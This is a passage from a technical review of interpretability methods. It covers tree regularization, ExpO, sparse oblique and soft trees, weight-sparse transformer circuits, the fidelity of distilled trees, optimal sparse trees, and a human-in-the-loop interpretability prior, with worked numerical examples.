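Fidelity was about equal, but tree regularization took 30 to 73 times as long. On the parabola task, only tree regularization combined short paths with accurate predictions. Schaaf and colleagues attribute the poor result of their L1-orthogonal penalty partly to the task having only two features. In two dimensions, at most two of the first layer's 100 weight vectors can be at right angles to each other, which supports this explanation. The two penalties did about equally well on the iris data. On the other real datasets, the L1-orthogonal penalty gave the best combinations of AUC and path length, though sometimes by a small margin.

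The five failures are better evidence that tree regularization is hard to tune than that it cannot work. Wu and colleagues obtained results with the global penalty on one of the five datasets, the census income data. Schaaf and colleagues also used the same small surrogate, with 25 hidden units, throughout.

On the larger datasets, the L1-orthogonal penalty made networks easier for decision trees to imitate. Fidelity rose from 0.89 to 0.94 on data about Titanic passengers and from 0.81 to 0.92 on hospital readmissions of diabetes patients. But stronger penalties tended to make the trees less consistent. On the Titanic data, the trees from ten networks with different starting weights all agreed on every test example when the average path length was 4.7, but on only 70% of examples when it was 2.4.

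Schaaf and colleagues also question whether the shortest trees are the most useful. One of their trees for classifying mushrooms as edible or poisonous tests only whether the mushroom has no odor. Anyone can simulate this tree, but they found that it revealed too little about the network and preferred one with an average path length of 6.1. They did not test this preference on users.

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, penalize something else, the error of a simple explanation of each prediction. Their method, ExpO, samples m points x′ⱼ around a training example x and fits a linear function with coefficients β to the network's outputs there. The penalty is the average squared error of that fit:

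R(f, x) = (1/m) Σⱼ (f(x′ⱼ) − βᵀx′ⱼ)²

The training program averages this over the examples and adds it to the prediction loss with a weight γ. It can calculate the gradient directly because β comes from an ordinary least-squares formula. The method needs at least as many sampled points as there are features, so Plumb and colleagues also offer a version that takes less computation by varying one randomly chosen feature at a time.

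ExpO and tree regularization favor different functions. A fixed weighted sum of ten features has an ExpO penalty of zero, although a tree may need many tests to follow its slanted boundary. A tree needs only one test to represent a jump from low to high risk at age 62.5, but no straight line fits that jump well for patients near that age. Plumb and colleagues likewise write that tree regularization does not solve the problem ExpO addresses, and their main experiments therefore compare ExpO with ordinary training.

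On seven regression datasets, ExpO reduced the error of explanations from LIME by 28% to 97%. LIME is a popular tool that fits a linear model around one input. The networks' predictions became more accurate on three datasets and stayed about as accurate on the rest. When the task was to predict deaths in hospital among 9,104 patients, the explanations improved by at least half with no effect on accuracy.

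Plumb and colleagues then tested the explanations on people. Participants had to raise a predicted house price to a target by changing one unnamed feature at a time, and they saw a new explanation after each change. The 54 people in the final analysis needed 8.0 changes on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. The ExpO network's explanations were rated more useful by 28 participants and the ordinary network's by 11, while 15 had no preference. This is direct evidence that a training penalty can help users. However, participants had to change a prediction rather than work one out, and each explanation covered only inputs similar to a single house.

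### Trees on features that a network has learned

Box brightness is a fixed feature that discards most of an image. A network can instead compute the features, with a tree used only for the final decision. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, did this with the image network VGG16 on 16 classes of ImageNet photographs. They kept the convolutional layers, which turn an image into 8,192 numbers, and replaced the later layers with a tree.

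Each test in this tree is oblique, meaning it compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. An L1 penalty on the weights of every test removes most of the features. The training algorithm starts from a complete tree with random weights and improves all the tests at one depth together while tests at other depths stay fixed. For each example that reaches a test, the algorithm finds which branch currently gives the better prediction, then adjusts the weights to send the example that way. A test whose weights all shrink to zero is removed from the tree.

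| Model | Tests in tree | Features used | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | – | 8,192 | 6.79% |
| Tree, λ = 1 | 19 | 1,366 | 7.90% |
| Tree, λ = 33 | 15 | 408 | 9.56% |

The smaller tree has exactly one leaf per class and is less than three percentage points worse than the full network. To check whether the tree reflects how the network classifies images, Hada and colleagues used the tree's weights to choose which network features to switch off, for example to stop the network from ever predicting a certain class. The altered network usually behaved as the tree predicted.

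Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán applied the same idea to FashionMNIST in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*. Their tree used 400 features from LeNet-5, a small network. It had 12 leaves and an error of 11.7%, about one percentage point higher than the network's. The best CART tree, which tests one feature at each node, had 5,567 nodes and an error of 23.4%.

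They could also trace each test back to the part of the image it depends on. One test separates bags from sneakers mainly by the upper left of the picture, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has a gap. The network had mistaken an oddly shaped bag for a shoe, but when they drew in the missing corner, both the network and the tree classified it correctly.

These trees are small, but nobody could work through them by hand. The first test in the FashionMNIST tree uses a weighted sum of 122 numbers, and the four tests that lead to "sneaker" require 445 multiplications. A person would first have to compute the inputs to these tests by going through the convolutional layers.

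In both studies, the tree did not affect how the network was trained. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán say they have no way to train the two together because a tree has no usable gradient. Wu and colleagues used a surrogate for the same reason.

### Trees trained by gradient descent

A soft decision tree avoids that obstacle by replacing each yes-or-no decision with a number between 0 and 1. An input might go 80% to the right and 20% to the left, so it reaches every leaf to some degree. Its share at a leaf is the product of the shares along the path, and the tree's prediction is the sum of the leaves' predictions, weighted by these shares. Every step has a gradient, so the tree can be trained like a neural network.

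*Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues, 2024) trained such trees on 14 risk factors to predict deaths among 70,887 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, a successor to the database used for the sepsis experiments. The best soft tree had an AUC of 0.740, compared with 0.674 for CART. Random forests and XGBoost, which combine many trees, reached 0.747 and 0.751.

Soft trees improve on CART but are much harder for a person to simulate. Each test and each leaf uses a weighted sum of the risk factors, so even a full soft tree of depth 4, with 15 tests and 16 leaves, requires more than 400 multiplications per patient. Bertsimas and colleagues add a penalty that concentrates each patient in a few leaves, which also raised the average AUC at depth 4 from 0.689 to 0.708. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán nevertheless regard soft trees as black boxes, because every input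 passes through the whole tree. They also say that turning the soft answers into hard ones after training makes the tree considerably less accurate.

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) takes that last step for a program that learns when to maintain a bridge. The method uses an L1 penalty to remove irrelevant features from a soft tree, then converts it into a hard one. A test with only one feature left becomes an ordinary threshold. The method also removes branches that no input could reach. The worked example is a tree of depth 4.

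*TreePIN²* (2026) does the opposite, building a network from a finished tree. Each split becomes a pair of soft responses with the same feature and threshold, hidden units combine the responses along each path, and the leaves supply the initial output weights. Training can then change all these connections, so the trained network may no longer match the readable tree.

*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) helps to explain what a network can copy from a tree. It studies networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width and measures a function's complexity by roughly the least total weight such a network needs to represent it. By this measure, a score that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edges of a box is infinitely complex. But Kumar constructed a smooth score of finite complexity that reaches a fixed threshold inside the box and nowhere else. A network can therefore give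 the same yes-or-no answers as a tree even though its scores behave differently. Tree regularization compares only the yes-or-no answers, which are easier to match than the scores.

### Sparse transformers

The networks in these experiments are tiny compared with transformers, the networks behind modern language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make transformers easier to understand by removing most of their connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The aim was to find circuits that researchers can trace, where a circuit is a small set of units and connections that carries out a particular task.

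Researchers at OpenAI trained these models on Python code and devised 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as many units as possible while keeping the predictions accurate, then counted the remaining connections. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early layer produces one signal that detects any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end.

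Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary transformers of similar ability. The researchers thus used the circuit to predict the model's output on new inputs, which comes close to simulating it. But they had picked three circuits that looked simple, and each took them about a day of work.

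Reducing the number of non-zero weights while keeping the total number of weights fixed made circuits smaller but predictions of code worse. Making the model wider without adding non-zero weights improved both. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect the method to produce a leading model. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with added layers that translate between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed the ordinary model's answer.

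Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, as path length is in tree regularization. A circuit also covers just one task, whereas a global distilled tree covers every input. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore examines single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary transformers. But the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so an explanation that fits one task may not fit another.

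## Whether the distilled tree can stand for the network, or replace it

A doctor who works through a distilled tree reaches the network's prediction only when the tree and the network agree. When they disagree, the steps in the tree may all make medical sense and still lead to a different answer. Fidelity, the share of cases on which they agree, therefore limits what anyone can learn about the network by reading its tree.

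### Reported fidelity

In 2017 Wu and colleagues reported fidelity of about 85–90% for their tree-regularized GRUs, but the individual results vary more widely. For sepsis, fidelity ranged from 0.81 for death in hospital to 0.93 for the maximum vasopressor dose. For HIV, it ranged from 0.84 for a low CD4 count to 0.93 for mortality, and for speech it was 0.85. The feedforward networks with regional penalties had fidelities of 0.88 to 0.91 on six datasets.

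Wu and colleagues give no fidelity figures for networks trained without the penalty, so their figures do not show that it raised fidelity. The trees that Craven and Shavlik extracted from ordinary networks in 1996 had fidelities of 0.86 to 0.96, though on other tasks. Schaaf and colleagues found that tree regularization raised fidelity by at most 0.02 on the three small datasets where they got it to work. The penalty may mainly shorten the tree, leaving its fidelity about the same.

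At a fidelity of 0.90, the tree and the network give different answers for 100 of every 1,000 patients. With two possible labels, their accuracies can then differ by at most 10 points, depending on which of them is right more often in those cases. If F is the fidelity and q is the share of disagreements in which the network is right, then

tree accuracy = network accuracy − (1 − F)(2q − 1)

Suppose the network is right for 850 of the 1,000 patients, including 70 of the 100 on whom the two disagree. The tree is right for the other 30 of those 100, so its accuracy is 81%, compared with the network's 85%. If the network were right in half of the disagreements, the two would be equally accurate.

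### Comparison with a constant answer

Fidelity can be high simply because the network nearly always makes the same prediction. If it predicts "no" for 98% of patient-hours, a tree that has no tests and always predicts "no" has a fidelity of 0.98.

Readers can roughly estimate how often the sepsis trees that Wu and colleagues printed in 2021 match the network by using the class counts at the leaves. They can then compare that rate with how often a constant answer would match, using the counts at the root.

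| Outcome | Reported fidelity | Constant answer matches | Printed tree matches | Network's rarer answers that the tree reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 81% | 65.0% | 97.6% | 97% |
| Death within 90 days | 88% | 93.6% | 97.9% | 83% |
| Ventilation | 90% | 85.1% | 98.0% | 90% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | 93% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 64% |

For two of the four outcomes, a constant answer would match the network more often than the distilled tree reportedly does. The comparison is only indicative, because the columns describe different networks. The reported fidelities were measured on test patients for GRUs with 50 units, while the printed trees come from GRUs with 100 units and λ = 2,000, and their counts appear to cover the training patients. The printed trees also match their own networks far better than the reported fidelities suggest. Overfitting is unlikely to explain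 a gap of up to 16 points, since each leaf must hold at least 1,000 patient-hours. The reported fidelities may come from networks with a weaker penalty, but the fidelity table does not list λ.

Even the better agreement figures can be misleading when the network rarely gives one of the two answers. The vasopressor tree matches its network on 99.0% of patient-hours, but always giving the more common answer would match it on 98.4%. The network gives the rarer answer 1,609 times. The tree reproduces 1,024 of these predictions, misses 585, and gives the rarer answer 415 times when the network does not. The rarer answer is probably the prediction of a high dose, and so the one a doctor would most want to understand. The ventilation tree is much more informative, because it differs from its network 1,967 times, compared with 14,985 for a constant answer.

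The same problem can affect a regional tree. For patients with low SOFA scores (those whose organs are working relatively well), the printed tree for sedation has three tests and matches the network in 93.4% of cases. Always answering "no" would match it in 92.2%, and the tree reproduces only 363 of the network's 675 predictions of sedation. A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without either how often a constant answer would match the network or the fidelity for each class.

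### What to do when they disagree

Wu and colleagues argue that perfect fidelity would be undesirable because it would mean the network had learned nothing beyond the tree's boundaries. They want the network to use more complicated rules for cases that a small tree handles badly.

But with yes-or-no predictions, a network can be more accurate than its tree only because of the cases where they disagree. In the example with 1,000 patients, the network's entire four-point advantage comes from the 100 patients for whom the tree's prediction differs from the network's. The predictions that justify using the network are therefore ones that nobody can work out from the tree.

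They also point out that users can always tell when the tree and the network disagree. A program can run both models on each patient and flag any disagreement, so that doctors take more care with those predictions. This is an advantage over an explanation whose errors go unnoticed. However, the check requires running the network, so a person working by hand from the tree alone cannot tell whether the network would give the same answer.

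The doctor must also decide what to do with a flagged prediction. In the example, the network is right for 780 of the 900 patients on whom the models agree (87%) and for 70 of the 100 on whom they disagree. The doctor could reasonably treat a flagged prediction as weak and rely on clinical judgment instead. But if the network were right in 95 of the 100 disagreements, the doctor would be discarding some of the network's best predictions. Researchers could measure q on held-out patients, but Wu and colleagues do not report it.

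Flags might also be too frequent to be useful. If each test example is one patient-hour, the reported fidelities imply more than one disagreement every two hours across the five sepsis outcomes combined, or about eight over an average patient's record.

High fidelity on real patients doesn't guarantee that the tree and the network will agree on hypothetical ones. A doctor creates a hypothetical patient by changing an input, such as age, to see whether the prediction changes. An 85-year-old with the laboratory results of a healthy 30-year-old may be unlike anyone in the data, and the tree and the network may make quite different predictions for such a patient. The doctor would have to run the network on the altered inputs to learn what it predicts.

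### The case for deploying a simple model

If the tree is about as accurate as the network, a hospital could use the tree and discard the network. The network would then have served only to train a tree by gradient descent. Everyone could follow every prediction, and fidelity would no longer matter. If the tree is clearly less accurate, the hospital has a reason to keep the network, but the network's advantage lies in predictions that the tree does not explain.

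One defense of keeping both is that the tree was never meant to replace the network, and that the penalty might make the network itself simpler inside, so researchers could inspect it more easily when something goes wrong. Wu and colleagues did not test this. They examined their networks' predictions, not how the hidden units produce them, and a simple boundary can come from a complicated calculation. If a failure occurs in a case where the network and tree disagree, the tree would not help find the cause.

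The best-known argument for using simple models from the start is in Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Part of the argument is that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model and make it unnecessary, while any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, Rudin argues, people cannot trust the explanation and so cannot trust the model either.

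The last step of the argument goes too far, because researchers can measure a network's accuracy on new patients without any explanation, and flagging the cases where the tree and the network disagree shows which explanations are wrong. The argument is stronger against using the tree to audit the network, because an auditor who approves every branch has approved the tree, which is a different model from the network.

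Rudin also argues that two models can make nearly the same predictions from different variables. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only variables correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. The approximation could then match the scores well and still misrepresent how COMPAS produces them.

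A recurrent network and its tree can make the same prediction for different reasons. A GRU might predict ventilation because a patient's breathing has been getting worse for six hours, while its tree, which receives only the current measurements, tests the level of consciousness. The two would agree, so no flag would appear, and the doctor would see a reason that the network did not use. Tree regularization does not rule this out, because the penalty depends only on the network's predictions.

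Replacing the network with a short tree would reduce exposure to data-entry errors, because the tree needs fewer inputs. Rudin notes that COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so with a 1% error rate in data entry, most defendants' forms would contain at least one mistake. At the same rate, about 30% of patients would have an error in at least one of the 35 measurements that the sepsis network needs, but only about 4% would have an error in any of the four that the vasopressor tree uses.

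### Whether simple models are less accurate

These advantages would matter less if simple models predicted much worse. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, particularly for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

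Another example is a list of rules that the CORELS algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these conditions holds:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses.
- The person has more than three prior offenses.

Anyone can apply this list in seconds, and its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, as Rudin acknowledges, so the comparison is not evidence about deep networks.

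Wu and colleagues used structured medical data with meaningful features, yet their best GRUs had clearly higher AUCs than standalone trees. Part of the gap may arise because the GRUs could use earlier hours, while the trees had only the current observations. A data scientist following Rudin's advice would add features such as the change in blood pressure over the past six hours, and might then find a smaller gap. The published comparisons do not include trees with such features.

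Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organizations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Wu and colleagues already report this for CART, but Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare a 1984 tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network.

### Optimal sparse trees

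CART can miss a good tree because it chooses one split at a time. Suppose a patient is at risk if exactly one of two drugs is present, and half of the patients take each drug, independently of the other. Splitting on either drug alone leaves half of each group at risk, the same proportion as before the split. CART may therefore start with an irrelevant feature, even though a tree that tests both drugs would classify every patient correctly.

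Algorithms for optimal sparse trees look for the tree with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + α × number of leaves

If α is 0.01, each extra leaf has to correct the predictions for at least 1% of the training cases. CART uses the same kind of objective for pruning, but it only considers cut-down versions of the tree it has already grown, while an optimal algorithm considers every tree up to a chosen depth. Rudin notes that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. When a greedy method does badly, it is unclear whether the class of model is too simple or the search missed a better tree.

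The main technique for avoiding a full search is branch and bound. Suppose an algorithm has already found a tree that starts with blood pressure and has an objective of 0.20. If it can prove that no tree starting with age gets below 0.22, it can discard all those trees without building them. The search can still be very long. Thirty-five measurements with ten thresholds each give 350 yes-or-no features, and searching trees of depth 5 can then involve about 170 trillion subproblems in the worst case.

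A faster method comes from Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*. They found that greedy choices do most of their damage near the root and very little near the leaves. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore works in stages:

1. It searches all combinations of splits down to a "lookahead" depth, using branch and bound.
2. It scores each combination by completing the tree greedily below that depth.
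3. It keeps the best combination and replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal subtrees.

In the main experiments, the trees had a maximum depth of 5 and the lookahead depth was 2. On bicycle rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, while the optimal algorithm GOSDT took about 1,000, and SPLIT's trees were about as good on test data. A variant called LicketySPLIT, which looks ahead one split at a time, usually took about a second. Babbar and colleagues also prove that on some data SPLIT is almost perfectly accurate while a greedy algorithm does little better than guessing.

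Such extreme cases are rare in practice. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier studies that found optimal trees were one or two percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on average, and up to 10 points more accurate on some datasets. But Rudin mentions a commercial package from 2017 whose optimized trees reportedly often did no better than CART.

SPLIT also requires yes-or-no features, so users must first convert a medical measurement such as blood pressure into a set of thresholds, and poorly chosen thresholds can exclude the best split. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (2025) addresses finding optimal trees on continuous data. Babbar and colleagues compared their trees with those of other tree algorithms, not with neural networks, so their results show that CART can be beaten but not that an optimal tree would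 match a GRU.

Another version, RESPLIT, returns many near-optimal trees instead of one. On the bicycle data, 370 of the 380 trees it found were within 0.01 of the best objective. On spam email data, only 850 of 1,422 were, although most of the others came close. Having many trees to choose from could help with a request that tree regularization cannot easily meet. The intensive-care specialist who wanted oxygen tested nearer the top of a tree could look for one that does so and is almost as accurate.

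### Distilled trees against CART

Tree regularization might still be a good way to find trees, whether or not the network is kept. In 2021 Wu and colleagues compared the AUC of distilled trees with that of trees CART had fitted to the true labels, a comparison missing from their earlier results. They used the critical care data to predict vasopressor treatment and tested both global and regional penalties. The distilled trees had higher AUCs than the CART trees at short path lengths, most clearly in the middle of the range. With weak penalties and long paths, the distilled trees were less faithful to their networks.

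This is the most direct evidence that training a network can lead to better trees than fitting them directly to the data. But it covers only one treatment, and Wu and colleagues plot the results without stating the size of the difference. The evidence also strengthens the case for discarding the network, because the better the distilled tree predicts, the less accuracy a hospital would lose by using it alone.

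Both kinds of tree come from CART, so the advantage must come from the labels. True labels reflect chance events, such as a patient getting an unexpected treatment, and CART may add splits to fit them. A network averages over many similar patients, which removes some of this noise, and the penalty pushes its predictions toward a pattern that CART can describe in a few tests. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it.

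Whether CART was a strong enough baseline remains open. Researchers could settle this by fitting CART and optimal trees of equal size to the same patients, training each kind on the true labels and, separately, on the network's predictions. Wu and colleagues made this comparison only with CART. If optimal trees trained on the true labels did as well as distilled trees, the network would be unnecessary. If optimal trees did better when trained on the network's predictions, the network would be worth training even for someone who only wanted a tree. GOSDT, an algorithm for finding optimal trees, appeared in 2020, before the 2021 paper, but it would have been slow on 35 continuous measurements.

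### Limitations that Wu and colleagues acknowledge

One limitation that Wu and colleagues listed in 2021 is that their method needs features that are meaningful to people, and somebody has to construct these if the data doesn't already include them. They expect that dividing pictures into boxes, as they did for digits and clothing, would not be enough for richer images, and that speech or touch data would need quite different features. They regard medicine as a good fit because patient records already consist of quantities that doctors understand.

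They also acknowledge that some trees remain too large. They suggest that a person may be able to simulate a tree with an average path length of up to 10, but that one above 20 would be extremely laborious or impossible to follow. In 2017 they had described trees with path lengths of up to 25 as small enough to simulate by hand. The speech model fails the later, stricter standard because they could reduce its path length only from 60 to 30 before losing too much accuracy. The printed speech tree has much shorter paths than these figures suggest, but its tests compare coefficients of a sound spectrum with thresholds, and few people could relate those coefficients to anything they hear.

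The list does not include fidelity, but for a doctor who wants to know why the network made a particular prediction, the network's disagreements with the tree may be a more serious limitation than the tree's length.

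## Choosing models by timing people: the human-in-the-loop interpretability prior

Tree regularization uses average path length as a proxy for how easily a person can work through a tree. A computer can calculate this proxy thousands of times during training, but the trees with the shortest paths may not be the ones people find easiest. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) measured ease directly by timing people as they predicted a model's output.

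Gradient descent changes a network's weights thousands of times, and nobody can run a user study after every change. Lage and colleagues therefore leave people out of the training itself. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a large, varied collection of models and keep those that reach a chosen accuracy.
2. Pick one of these models to test.
3. Time people as they predict its output for a handful of inputs.
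4. Use the times to estimate how long people would take with the untested models, pick the next model to test, and repeat.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, return the model with the best score.

The method can only find a model already in the collection. If every accurate model in it is hard to follow, timing people will not produce an easier one. Tree regularization, by contrast, changes the network's weights to make it simpler.

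### The objective

Lage and colleagues look for the model M that maximizes

p(X|M) p(M)

where X is the data. The likelihood p(X|M) is high when the model predicts the data well, and the prior p(M) is high when people find the model easy to simulate. Maximizing this product is the same as minimizing −log p(X|M) − log p(M), in which the first term acts as the prediction loss and the second as the penalty. Tree regularization fits the same scheme, with a prior proportional to exp(−λΩ), where Ω is the average path length. That formula assumes in advance that shorter paths are better, while Lage and colleagues estimate the prior from people's response times.

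Their likelihood depends only on the model's error rate e:

p(X|M) ∝ exp(−C × L(e))

C is a constant, and two settings, ε and β, determine the loss L:

- If e is at most (1 − β)ε, the loss is 0.
- If e is between (1 − β)ε and (1 + β)ε, the loss is (e − (1 − β)ε)² / (4βε).
- If e is higher still, the loss is e − ε.

For example, when ε = 0.10 and β = 0.5, a model has no loss if it is wrong on at most 5% of cases. The loss is 0.002 at an error rate of 7% and 0.10 at 20%.

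In practice the last two cases never arise, because Lage and colleagues discard every model whose error rate is above (1 − β)ε. The remaining models all have the same likelihood, so the search is for the one with the highest prior. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, suggested dropping the probabilities and requiring only accuracy above a threshold and fast responses.

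### The human-interpretability score

The prior is the average of a human-interpretability score over the inputs. For an input x, the score is a maximum response time minus the mean time people take to predict the model's output for x, or 0 if the mean time is above the maximum.

Suppose the cap is 60 seconds and people work through two trees for the same three mushrooms. With tree A they take 8, 12 and 25 seconds on average, so the scores are 52, 48 and 35, with a mean of 45. With tree B they take 6, 9 and 75 seconds, so the scores are 54, 51 and 0, with a mean of 35. Tree A has the higher prior even though people were faster with tree B on two of the three mushrooms. The cap limits the effect of unusually long times, such as when a participant takes a phone call. Without it, the third score for tree B would be −15. When every mean time is below the cap, ranking models by score is the same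 as ranking them by mean response time.

Lage and colleagues scored the trees in their main experiments only by mean response time and excluded no responses, so the score does not depend on whether people answer correctly. A tree that people misread quickly would therefore score better than one they read correctly but slowly. A NIPS reviewer argued that the misread tree should count as uninterpretable. A stricter score could count a wrong answer as taking the full 60 seconds.

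The preprint defined the score as the negative inverse of the mean response time. This formula ranks models in the wrong order, since a mean of 5 seconds gives −0.2 and a mean of 20 seconds gives a higher score, −0.05. A reviewer asked about it, and the conference version uses the cap instead. The mistake did not affect the search, which was already looking for low response times.

### Collecting accurate models

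Lage and colleagues used one artificial dataset and three public ones. They trained decision trees on the artificial dataset and two of the public ones, and neural networks on the remaining public one.

| Dataset | Examples | What the models predict | Models | Accuracy threshold | Accuracy for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 90,000 | An artificial label | 500 trees | 90% | Slightly under 90% using only the two easy features |
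| Mushroom | 8,000 | Edible or poisonous | 500 trees | 95% | 100% for the best trees |
| Census | 20,000 | Income above $50,000 | 500 trees | 80% | 83% for the best trees |
| Covertype | 580,000 | Type of forest cover | 250 networks | 75% | 71% for logistic regression |

To get varied trees, they chose the settings of the tree-fitting algorithm at random. The maximum depth ranged from 1 to 7, and the minimum number of examples in a leaf was 1, 10 or 100. The algorithm could also consider a random subset of the features at each split, or choose thresholds at random. They then pruned each tree as Wu and colleagues did.

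This procedure finds only the trees that its random settings produce. A later algorithm, PRAXIS, searches more systematically. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) report in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* that PRAXIS regularly recovers almost all of the sparse trees that perform nearly as well as the best one.

Varying random settings may not be enough to make networks differ. In *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018) found that when several simple rules fit the training data equally well, ordinary training tends to blend them. In one experiment, the data had eight features and four rules, each based on its own pair of features. All four rules agreed on the label of every training example. A standalone tree fitted the training data perfectly, but on test data where the rules disagreed, it matched the individual rules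 only 54% to 77% of the time. Ordinary networks also learned a mixture of the four.

Their solution is to train several networks together and penalize them for relying on the same features in the same way. The penalty uses each network's input gradient, a list of how much its output would change if each feature increased slightly. For two networks with gradients v and w at some input, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

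(v · w)² / (|v|² |w|²)

Gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) are nearly parallel and give a penalty of 0.92, while gradients of (3, 4) and (4, −3) are perpendicular and give 0. With this penalty, four networks trained together closely recovered the four rules. Lage and colleagues used the same penalty on groups of up to four networks and also varied the networks' size and L1 and L2 penalties. Networks that rely on different features can still be equally hard to follow, so the procedure makes the collection more varied but doesn't guarantee that it includes one that is easy to follow.

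### What the thresholds cost in accuracy

Users set the threshold before searching for an easy model, so they decide in advance how much accuracy they are willing to lose. On the mushroom data, the best trees were right every time, so a threshold of 95% allowed a loss of up to five percentage points. On the census data, the threshold allowed a loss of up to three points. With tree regularization, users learn the loss only after training.

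The search also ignores differences in accuracy above the threshold. If people took 10.0 seconds with a mushroom tree that was right 95% of the time and 10.5 seconds with a perfect one, the method would select the less accurate tree. Few people would accept that when deciding whether a mushroom is poisonous. Users can set a higher threshold, but fewer models will then pass, and these may be more alike.

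Lage and colleagues set the accuracy thresholds partly to keep the collections varied. In the synthetic data, two features allow a simple rule with lower accuracy, two others allow a more accurate but more complicated one, and the last two are noise. They deliberately excluded the simplest models by setting the threshold just above the simple rule's accuracy, because otherwise the algorithm would have learned the same simple tree repeatedly. For the networks, they set the threshold above the accuracy of logistic regression to justify using a more complex model, but they do not give the best network's accuracy, so the possible loss of accuracy is unknown.

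The true losses could also be larger than the thresholds suggest. Lage and colleagues measured accuracy on the same validation data they used to prune the trees and discard weak models, and did not report accuracy on separate test data. Some models may have passed partly by luck and would do worse on new cases.

### Choosing which model to test next

Timing people on all 500 trees would take too long, so the method uses each result to estimate response times for similar models. It makes these estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) compares to a function that returns the mean and variance of a bell curve instead of a single number. For each untested model, the mean is the estimated response time and the variance measures the uncertainty of that estimate.

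The estimates depend on how similar the models are. For two models a distance d apart, a common formula for the correlation between their response times is

k = exp(−d²/2)

The correlation is 1 for identical models and falls toward 0 as models become less alike. Lage and colleagues describe each tree by a list of its feature importances, which measure how much each feature contributes to the tree's splits, and calculate the distance between these lists. For networks, they use the average size of the input gradients instead.

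Suppose people took 20 seconds with tree A and 12 seconds with tree B, giving a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4. Two more trees, C and D, are untested. C is at a distance of 0.5 from B, which gives a correlation of 0.88, and D is at a distance of 2, which gives 0.14. Assume that A is so different from the other three that its correlation with them is practically zero. The estimate for C is then

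16 + 0.88 × (12 − 16) ≈ 12.5 seconds

with a standard deviation of 4 × √(1 − 0.88²) ≈ 1.9 seconds. For D the estimate is 15.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 4.0. D's estimate stays close to the overall mean, and its uncertainty is almost as large as if nobody had tested B.

The method tests the model with the lowest value of

μ − κσ

where μ is the estimated response time, σ is the standard deviation of that estimate, and κ sets how much uncertainty counts in a model's favor. (Lage and colleagues call σ the variance, but in the rule they adopt it is the standard deviation.) With κ = 1, C has a value of 10.6 and D has 11.5, so the next quiz is about C. With κ = 2 the values are 8.7 and 7.5, and the next quiz is about D. A higher κ favors models that people might find very easy but that nobody has tested anything like.

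The rule comes from Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), who analyzed it in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. They explain that always testing the option with the best estimate tends to get stuck on one that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Always testing the most uncertain option wastes tests on options unlikely to be good. They also prove that with a suitable, slowly growing κ, the average gap between the tested options and the best one very probably shrinks toward zero as testing continues.

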